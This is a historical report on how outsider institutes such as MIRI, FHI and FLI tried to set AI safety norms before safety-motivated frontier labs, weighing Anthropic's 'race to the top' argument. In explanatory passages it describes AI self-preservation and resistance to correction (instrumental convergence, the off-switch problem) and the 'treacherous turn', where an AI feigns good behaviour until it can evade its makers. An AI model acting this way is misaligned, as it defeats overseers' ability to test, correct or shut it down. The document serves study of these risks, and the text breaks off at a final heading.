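# AI safety norm-setting before safety-motivated frontier labs existed

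## What is being tested, and who were the outsiders?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One branch deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People in this branch worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and about existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them now work for the companies that build the most capable systems. For much of the period between 2000 and 2021, a few small institutes did this work, and they built no leading systems and had no authority over anyone who did.

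These institutes were among the outsiders, the people and organizations that tried to shape AI development without building leading AI systems themselves. The outsiders' record bears on an ongoing dispute about strategy. Some people who fear advanced AI have concluded that they must build it to influence how others build it. If the outsiders changed how developers behaved, the case for that conclusion is weaker.

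### Five small institutes

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and two internet entrepreneurs founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first planned to build superhuman AI itself, then turned to the mathematics of making such a system safe. It never came close to producing a leading model.

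The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study existential risks and other questions about the very long run. It employed philosophers, mathematicians and, later, policy researchers until Oxford closed it in 2024.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Its subjects include AI, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse.

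Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and three others start the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area in 2014. FLI gives grants, brings researchers together and campaigns in public. It organised the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, was the last of the five to be founded, in 2016. It was led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Because CHAI does technical research on alignment and trains doctoral students, it was closer to mainstream computer science than the other four.

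The five shared people, donors and ideas, so they do not amount to five independent attempts at the same thing.

### The claim and its rival

A frontier lab is an organisation that builds some of the most capable AI systems of its time. A safety-motivated lab is a frontier lab whose founders give reducing the risks of advanced AI as a main reason it exists. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, is the clearest example. In a letter to investors that accompanied the company's filing to sell shares, its founders wrote that they had started it largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

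This report tests the frontier view, the claim that safety norms spread only if someone who cares about safety builds frontier AI. Anthropic has defended its existence with several arguments over the years, not all of them about norms.

The longest early defence, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gives four reasons why "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from work on them. Anthropic adds that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because some experiments require taking the model apart or retraining it.

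One could accept all of this and still think that norms come from somewhere else. The independent researcher Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, complained roughly that the essay doesn't explain how the company's conduct would affect other labs, or why they would take any notice of the safety work it published.

Later statements come closer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes the company as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would be worse to "cede" the frontier "to developers less focused on safety". This argument concerns who holds the frontier, while the argument about norms is known as "race to the top". When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks), it recalled that with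 the first version it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave the fullest restatement in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei wrote that by building responsibly, Anthropic could "raise the bar for the entire industry", and that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

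Amodei's "hugely more effective" is a weaker claim than "only". One clear case of outsiders changing the conduct of an indifferent developer would disprove the strong claim, that a safety-minded builder is necessary. It would not disprove Amodei's version, because such change could be possible from outside and still be much easier from inside. Testing his version requires comparing how far norms spread before 2021 with how far they spread afterwards.

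The rival position, the outsider view, consists of two claims that people often conflate. The first is that outsiders can set norms through persuasion, professional training, public embarrassment or law. The second is that joining the frontier makes matters worse, because each serious new competitor adds to race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to be first. Someone could hold either claim without the other, for example by believing that outsiders are powerless but that new labs are still harmful.

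Anthropic concedes that the second part describes a real danger. In its 2023 essay, it calls for "every effort" to avoid safety-motivated research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also warns that caution leaves the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The essay also recounts that several future founders of Anthropic worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that AI models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, and that their team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Anthropic gives this history as a reason to expect fast progress, while critics see it as an example of safety-minded people causing that progress.

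*What could be more topical on the EAF* presents a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier, then released models that did. The piece appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use calculation to decide how to do good, many of whom work on AI risk. The dispute has since grown, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

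In the October exchange with Amodei, his critic Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, listed things Anthropic had done that looked like racing, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and its dropping of earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered with steps that had cost the company money, such as its support for a Californian AI safety law. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepted that the costs were substantial. Amodei and Calvin disagreed about the balance, but both judged a developer by what it gave up.

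### What a norm is and how one spreads

In this history, a norm is a shared expectation about how AI developers ought to behave, whether or not any law backs it. This adapts the definition in a political science paper, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), of a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given ...". The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from other regularities, because breaking a norm draws disapproval. Most AI developers use the same few kinds of chip, for example, but this is not a norm, since nobody thinks worse of a developer that uses something else.

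Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications people give because of it. For example, American officials kept explaining why they had to go on using land mines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do unless they recognised an emerging norm against mines. A norm can therefore exist while a powerful actor is breaking it, and one has to establish separately whether the norm exists and whether anyone's behaviour changed. Similarly, an AI lab that publishes a long defence of a risky decision shows that it recognises an expectation, even though it has still taken the decision.

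Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong ideas about proper conduct name a problem and dramatise it. They usually need an organisation to work from. One such entrepreneur was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The rule that armies must treat the wounded and their medics as neutral is largely due to him. To persuade commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, he argued that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

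Finnemore and Sikkink call the next stage a cascade. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, the rest follow much faster and for different reasons. They want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. Women's suffrage sped up in this way. The first women's rights convention met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, many without any domestic pressure. The tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and some states matter more than others. A state is "critical" if its refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. In the campaign against land mines, countries that neither made nor used mines were not critical. Britain and France made them, and their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 may have helped set off the rush of support later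 that year. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

The last stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm out of habit and stop discussing it. Much of this happens through professional training, where doctors, soldiers and economists learn their profession's values along with its skills. A norm may never get this far, or even reach the tipping point. Many of the women who campaigned for the vote also campaigned against alcohol, but the campaign against alcohol never reached a critical mass.

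The model concerns states, and AI developers are mostly companies, but this difference matters less than it might seem. Finnemore and Sikkink note that environmental activists sometimes skip governments and press firms directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's foam sandwich boxes. Frontier labs can therefore take the place of critical states in the model. Everybody agrees that a norm about building advanced AI achieves little until the builders adopt it, but they disagree over whether at least one builder must have cared beforehand. Dunant was not a general, and the generals he won over had not been looking for a humanitarian cause. However, he could offer them a rule that required little of them and protected their own wounded too. I do not think the analogy alone settles whether the outsiders in AI had anything comparable to offer.

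### Four levels of uptake

Finnemore and Sikkink's stages describe a whole population of adopters. They fit awkwardly when there are only a handful of labs, because a third of the population, their rough tipping point, is one or two companies. For AI, it is more informative to ask how far a single developer has adopted a norm. Four levels are enough for this: the norm is voiced, endorsed, written into the developer's policy, and followed even when the developer has to give something up.

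Suppose a parent writes to the local newspaper about the fumes outside a school and says that drivers should switch off their engines while they wait. The parent has voiced a norm. The owner of a taxi firm endorses it by signing the parent's petition, so someone in the trade has agreed in public but has not yet done anything. The norm becomes policy when she puts it in the handbook that her drivers must obey, and a passenger can then complain if a driver breaks it. Finally, a driver follows the norm against his own interest when he turns off his engine on a freezing morning and sits for twenty minutes without heating.

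Voicing and endorsing a norm belong to the emergence stage. Writing it down is what Finnemore and Sikkink call institutionalisation, which usually comes before a cascade and helps it along, because a written rule makes clear what counts as a breach. Amodei and Calvin were arguing about the top level, which is complying with a norm when doing so requires a sacrifice. A frontier lab might lose money, months of time, or credit for a discovery it chose not to publish. Compliance without any sacrifice proves little, because the lab might have acted the same way without the norm.

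### Three periods and what to expect of them

The years before Anthropic was founded fall into three periods, according to who was building AI. From 2000 to 2010, no serious builder professed a safety motive. In 2010, DeepMind was founded in London by a group that included people worried about AGI. OpenAI followed at the end of 2015, presenting itself as a safer alternative to leaving AGI to ordinary companies.

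| Period | Builders with a professed safety motive | If the frontier view is right | If the outsider view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | None | Outsiders voice norms and developers ignore them | Outsiders voice norms and slowly win some endorsement from researchers |
| 2010–2015 | DeepMind | Uptake begins at DeepMind and reaches others through its example | Endorsement spreads through the research field, whatever DeepMind does |
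| 2015–2021 | DeepMind and OpenAI | These two write the first policies and bear the first costs; rivals copy them | Developers with no professed safety motive also change their conduct under outside pressure, and the race speeds up as safety-minded builders join it |

Much of what happened will fit both the outsider view and the frontier view. If DeepMind or OpenAI adopted a norm that MIRI or FHI had been urging, either side could claim the case, since the idea came from outsiders and a frontier developer took it up. Developers whose leaders did not start them out of fear of AGI, such as Google's other research groups, Facebook or Microsoft, provide a better test. If one of them made a real sacrifice to change its conduct, with a traceable push from outside and no safety-minded rival to imitate, that would count heavily against the strong form of the frontier view.

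Even a case like that would come from a very small sample. There were perhaps half a dozen developers that mattered, and there is no history without DeepMind and OpenAI to compare with ours. Conditions were cleanest before 2010, when there was no safety-minded developer to confound the result, but hardly anyone then was close enough to AGI for a norm about building it to constrain them. By the time there were developers worth persuading, two of the leading ones already said they took AI risk seriously, and some of Anthropic's later founders were working inside OpenAI.

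Another difficulty is that the outsiders, if they failed, may have done so because of the kind of norm they were promoting. A frontier lab promoting the same norm in 2005 might have done no better. Finnemore and Sikkink report evidence that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and when the chain from cause to harm is short. Land mines fit that description very well. Existential risk from AI involved potential harm to everyone, but through a long and disputed chain of events, from machines that nobody had yet built.

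Money also distorts the comparison, but in a predictable direction. For most of these years, no one earned much from the systems in question. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and sold no access to its language models until 2020, whereas Nolan describes the Anthropic of late 2026 as a $1 trillion public company. Developers in the earlier period therefore gave up less revenue by holding back. A success for the outsiders in 2017 is weak evidence that the same methods would work now, but a failure is stronger evidence that they wouldn't, because developers who would not change course when little was at stake are unlikely to be easier to influence today.

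## How did MIRI and FHI put the risk from advanced AI on the agenda?

MIRI's founders started with something close to the frontier view, that the way to make superhuman AI turn out well was to build it first. Until 2006, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that is benevolent and whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from 2001, described the goals and mental architecture he thought such a system would need. That summer the institute launched Flare, a programming language to help write a Friendly AI, and issued guidelines on Friendly AI. It cancelled Flare two years later, and there is no sign that any developer adopted the guidelines.

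The plan changed because Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, a shift that Timelines dates to 2000–2003. Building a superintelligence as soon as possible makes sense if intelligence brings goodness with it. Otherwise, even a well-meaning nonprofit would endanger everybody by building one before working out how to give it good goals.

The institute took about ten years to act fully on this. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear exactly when MIRI stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. In 2007 MIRI made Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI, its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. By 2010, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and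 colleagues gave the institute's aim as preventing a catastrophe. Yet in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), MIRI's staff still described their outreach as partly "laying the groundwork for building an FAI [Friendly AI] team in the future". It was 2013 before the institute's tax forms put research and public awareness first and mentioned building an AI only "as necessary".

Meanwhile MIRI was finding an audience. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* for academics who studied disasters. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, and it opens with a warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. One of his examples was an old and probably apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the test photographs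 but failed in the field, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story to show that a system can appear to have learned what its makers wanted when it has learned something else.

The Singularity Summit, an annual conference that MIRI ran from 2006 to 2012, reached technologists and investors, and DeepMind's founders approached one of their first backers there. The blog LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, drew a younger crowd, and MIRI recruited many of its visiting fellows from it. The institute was little known outside these circles. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) attributes everything its author knew of the subject to two blogs and a conversation with MIRI's president.

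### The three arguments

The case that MIRI and FHI made rests on three ideas, which Bostrom and others named and tidied up between 2008 and 2014.

The view Yudkowsky had come to accept is known as the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's 2012 version, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score in a chess program that searches for the highest-scoring moves, the program will search for ways to lose. It will be just as good at this, and searching will not correct the goal. Bostrom's example, from 2003, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips.

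Some philosophers would object that a mind able to grasp moral truths would be moved by them. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly partly to avoid this objection, since a planner need not grasp moral truths to plan well. A more practical objection is that the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. A developer who trains a system on human behaviour may get goals much closer to human ones than a random draw would produce. The thesis removes one reason not to worry, but forecasting disaster requires further premises.

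In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same few intermediate goals, an idea now called instrumental convergence. Burden and colleagues list these as self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, acquiring resources, and keeping one's present goal. For example, an AI built to make paperclips can't make them if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will make fewer if someone gives it a new goal, so it has a reason to resist correction. It can also always use more metal and energy, including what people need, even if it bears them no ill will.

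Giving the machine a more modest goal would not obviously help. If its owners told it to make exactly a million paperclips and stop, there would always be some chance that it had miscounted, so it would count again and then build more equipment to count with. Bostrom calls this sort of outcome "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns more and more of the world into equipment that serves its goal.

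All of this assumes a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score, however extreme the action or small the gain. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know, don't obviously behave like that. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raised a related objection in a 2012 LessWrong post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI to donors. He distinguished agents from tools such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car, and has no use for self-preservation. Karnofsky thought MIRI had neglected the possibility that advanced AI would be a tool. The usual reply is that people will want systems that act for them, because acting is more useful than advising. The wide use of AI agents today supports this reply, although it doesn't follow that these agents maximise anything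 in the way Omohundro imagined.

The last of the three ideas is the oldest. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares AI self-improvement to a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to an expected total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself. With *k* at 0.9994, that is about 1,667 improvements, after which the process dies out. With *k* at 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. At first, an observer might hardly be able to tell the two systems apart. Yudkowsky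 concluded that slow progress in AI research is no evidence that a self-improving AI will also progress slowly, just as the years physicists spent on the first reactor were a poor guide to the speed of a chain reaction.

Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI associate, debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson argued that capability comes from many small innovations scattered across an economy, and that innovators copy and trade with one another, so no single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *k* also may not stay constant, since the easy improvements come first.

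If Hanson is right, the other two arguments still give reason to expect badly behaved systems, but people can learn from the early failures and fix later models, as they do with aircraft. If Yudkowsky is right, people may not be able to recover from the first serious failure. MIRI and FHI were urging a norm that developers should know how to control a superhuman AI before they build one. That norm is hard to justify without something like an intelligence explosion, or some other reason why mistakes could not be undone.

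### The first technical agenda

At the end of 2012 MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company. It then dropped the word "Singularity" from its name and announced in April 2013 that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. It held six workshops on logic, probability and self-reference between November 2012 and December 2013, most of them about a week long. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the last one and was running the institute eighteen months later. At the end of 2014 he and his colleague Benja Fallenstein collected the open problems in MIRI's first technical agenda. They asked, for example, how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to build one that lets its makers correct it.

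Their work on the second problem, with Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong, shows what this research was like. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for an ordinary day's work and has an off switch. Its designers must decide how many points it gets if someone presses the switch. If they choose 0, the AI has a reason to guard the switch. If they choose 20, it has a reason to alarm its operators until they press it. The natural compromise is 10, which removes both of these incentives but gives the AI a reason to gamble recklessly. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 30 points and otherwise yields nothing. On its own it is worth 3 points on average, so a sensible system would refuse it. But if the AI can provoke a shutdown after losing and collect 10 points, the gamble is worth 12 on average, more than the 10 it would get for ordinary work.

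The researchers did not solve the problem, but they turned a worry that had sounded like science fiction into a question whose answers a computer scientist could check on paper. The question was still about idealised agents, and a developer reading the work in 2014 would have found nothing to implement.

### How little money there was

Both institutes were tiny. FHI was started with a small part of the more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford in 2005, according to the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, including Anders Sandberg, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024).

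He reports that 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford school that Martin endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists come to a little over £4 million, about a third of the value of a single grant in 2018.

Even this overstates what FHI could spend on AI. Amlin paid for research into whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models of catastrophe. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of improving human abilities. Sandberg writes that staff sometimes took on less relevant research "just to pay the bills", and that AI was not a core part of their academic work until around 2011. His percentages add up to 100 without the EU grant or the $1.8 million that FLI gave FHI researchers in 2015, so they probably describe only the institute's core funding.

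MIRI was poorer still at first. It ended 2004 with about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), an examination of its tax forms by a reader with no ties to the institute. Two years later the investor Peter Thiel began giving on a larger scale, and in 2007 he and two other donors contributed $323,000 between them. In 2009 two former employees stole almost $119,000. In early 2011, staff told GiveWell that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Later tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show the following:

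| Year | MIRI's revenue | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 |

That is about $4.6 million spent in five years, some of it on running the Summit. The amount matters for the test because if developers ignored the outsiders in this period, one explanation is that there were so few of them.

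### The AAAI panel

In 2008 and 2009 a panel of 25 prominent AI researchers looked into the same worries. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The remit AAAI published included the prospect that computers would surpass human intelligence and the fear that people would lose control of them. The panel included Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain two years later, but nobody from MIRI or FHI.

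The panel discussed the question by email for months and met for a weekend at Asilomar in California. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members doubted the prospect of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. They noted that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". The panel was more worried about privacy, criminals using AI to write malicious software, and who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake.

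The panel's members agreed that it would be worth having better methods for checking what complex systems might do, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely one was. But the panel also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". If the likelihood still needed study, it was too early to reassure people about it. The only reason the chairs gave for members thinking an explosion unlikely was the disappointing pace of progress, and Yudkowsky had attacked that inference the year before.

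There is no sign that they had his chapter in mind. The report mentions novels, films and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted a technological utopia, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Horvitz told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture. MIRI was partly responsible for this association, because it had started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil, and a busy computer scientist could understandably have grouped the two together.

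In 2009 the outsiders, or at least the wider commotion they were part of, got the profession to discuss the subject, but not yet to accept their premises. Horvitz said he had felt that AAAI would have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati". AI has since advanced faster than the panel expected, but its doubts about loss of control are harder to judge, since much of that argument is still going on.

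One exception came that December, when the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, both for the first time. Students would now meet the idea during their professional training, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink expect professional norms to take hold, though a textbook mention falls short of establishing a norm.

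### From a chapter to *Superintelligence*

By Sandberg's account, Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI was "getting out of hand" and became the whole project. FHI staff discussed drafts in a study group, and in 2011 and 2012 the institute hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety.

FHI also took the argument to people who were trying to build AGI. In January 2011 it held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk, and attendees received an early manuscript of the book more than three years before it was published. FHI held its next such conference in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of AGI researchers in Oxford, and Russell gave the keynote at another in September 2013.

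*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in the summer of 2014, collects the arguments above and develops some of them further. Bostrom treats the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort and skill going into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of the work itself, that effort and skill grow along with its intelligence. Whether the system takes off then depends on how fast the difficulty rises. This is a more careful statement of what Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about.

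He also describes a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down. It may keep behaving well until it is strong enough not to need their approval. If that is right, a developer can't establish that a system is safe by watching it behave safely, so the ordinary practice of testing a product and then releasing it would not be enough.

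The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, Ough reports. In October 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

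Others were unimpressed. In November 2014 the online magazine *Edge* ran a discussion called "The Myth of AI", led by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, was still objecting in 2016, when he surveyed AI researchers himself to rebut Bostrom's survey figures. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that the book's case had never depended on superintelligence being close. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI.

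It is hard to establish how much of the attention was due to FHI. Sandberg says the book "helped spark a global conversation", but he warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and Oxford's archive catalogues it as an oral history (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). I would trust it on who was hired when and on money, where he is specific and has little to gain. Claims about influence need a second, independent source, and there are few good ones. Ough interviewed many former staff, but he quotes Sandberg's report for part of the story, and his magazine has taken money from the foundation that became FHI's largest funder. Burden and his co-authors come from the Cambridge centres that grew up alongside FHI, but they are more guarded than Sandberg, writing that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed.

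A rival explanation is that neural networks improved very quickly from 2012 onwards, first at recognising images and then at playing video games. Someone who began to worry about AI in 2014 might have been reading Bostrom or just the news. Most likely the two worked together, since Bostrom's book explained why the news might be alarming. The same arguments had been available in 2008, but hardly anyone outside the Summit and the blogs had taken them up.

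### Uptake by the end of 2014

On the four-level scale, the norm that developers should learn to control a superhuman AI before building it had been fully voiced in public and had begun to win endorsement. Among the endorsers, Musk and Hawking were famous, but neither built AI at the time, while Russell was influential among researchers. In autumn 2014, Horvitz helped launch a hundred-year study of AI's effects at Stanford, which grew out of his panel. Most machine learning researchers had said nothing about it.

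The only developer policy that might have come from MIRI's or FHI's influence was the AI ethics board Google set up when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. Timelines reports a belief that DeepMind's founders, along with Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had influenced this. All of them had ties to MIRI. But DeepMind's founders already took the risk seriously, so the board isn't evidence that outsiders could influence a developer who did not. No one has traced any policy at Facebook, Microsoft or Google's other research groups to MIRI or FHI, and no developer had given anything up.

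MIRI and FHI's audience included people who would go on to build advanced AI. Hassabis was at the Oxford conference in 2011. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist, was on Karnofsky and Tallinn's first call about MIRI's work that year, and in October 2013 he joined a meeting with MIRI about its strategy. Altman read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before he co-founded OpenAI.

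## How did safety become an accepted subject for machine learning researchers?

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through data or practice instead of following hand-written rules, produced most of AI's progress after 2012. Between 2015 and 2020, the outsiders had more success with machine learning researchers by urging a more modest norm than before. They argued that making AI safe is part of AI research, much as keeping bridges up is part of civil engineering. A researcher could accept this without believing in an intelligence explosion.

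### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old when it brought 79 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It kept journalists out, and participants agreed not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the planning committee included Google's Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. It also included Horvitz and Selman, whose AAAI panel had doubted most of MIRI's case in 2009.

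One session covered jobs and growth, one covered law, and one covered how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom, Musk and Selman spoke at the remaining session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Researchers who considered an intelligence explosion fiction still had plenty of reasons to attend, because the other three sessions covered different subjects.

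The conference led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and about 8,600 by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. These three had done much of the work behind the boom in neural networks.

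The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it did not commit signatories to anything, so signing it did not imply agreement with Bostrom. Etzioni signed it and was still disputing Bostrom's forecasts the following year. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI roughly as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

The document attached to the letter was more specific. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification is right. Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system. Control covers what people can do if they have built the system wrong and it is already running.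 The paper's example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for each bit of dirt it picks up. It does best by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

Near its end, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses AI that matches or surpasses people, though nobody knows how many of the accompanying open letter's signatories read that far. It argues that the chance of building such AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest research effort, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. It recommends work on systems that don't resist correction, citing MIRI.

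### Who got Musk's money

The signatures brought in money. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, $6 million of it for the first round. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, as quoted in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, and in July FLI chose 37 of them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

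The awards itemised in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) total $6.7 million, a little less than the $7.1 million the institute announced. About $4.8 million went to 32 research projects. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes the centre as a base for computer scientists, philosophers and policy analysts. Four conferences and training programmes shared the rest of the money.

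FHI's researchers received about 28% of the money, including funding for the centre, and MIRI received about 4%. Most of the rest went to university academics with established careers in other parts of AI, and no company received a grant. Russell received $342,727 to work on value alignment. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, received $200,000 to work on systems that can detect when something is unfamiliar.

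Many of the grants were small, at about $60,000 a year for three years, which is less than a graduate student costs. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was under-represented. If so, the programme largely missed the researchers whose methods the leading labs were about to scale up.

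The grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers after eighteen months, when Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme. It wrote that the programme had made safety research look more legitimate, and it traced a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, to one of the grants. It had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the programme, and FLI's staff read the review before publication, so the doubts deserve more weight than the praise.

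### The shutdown problem

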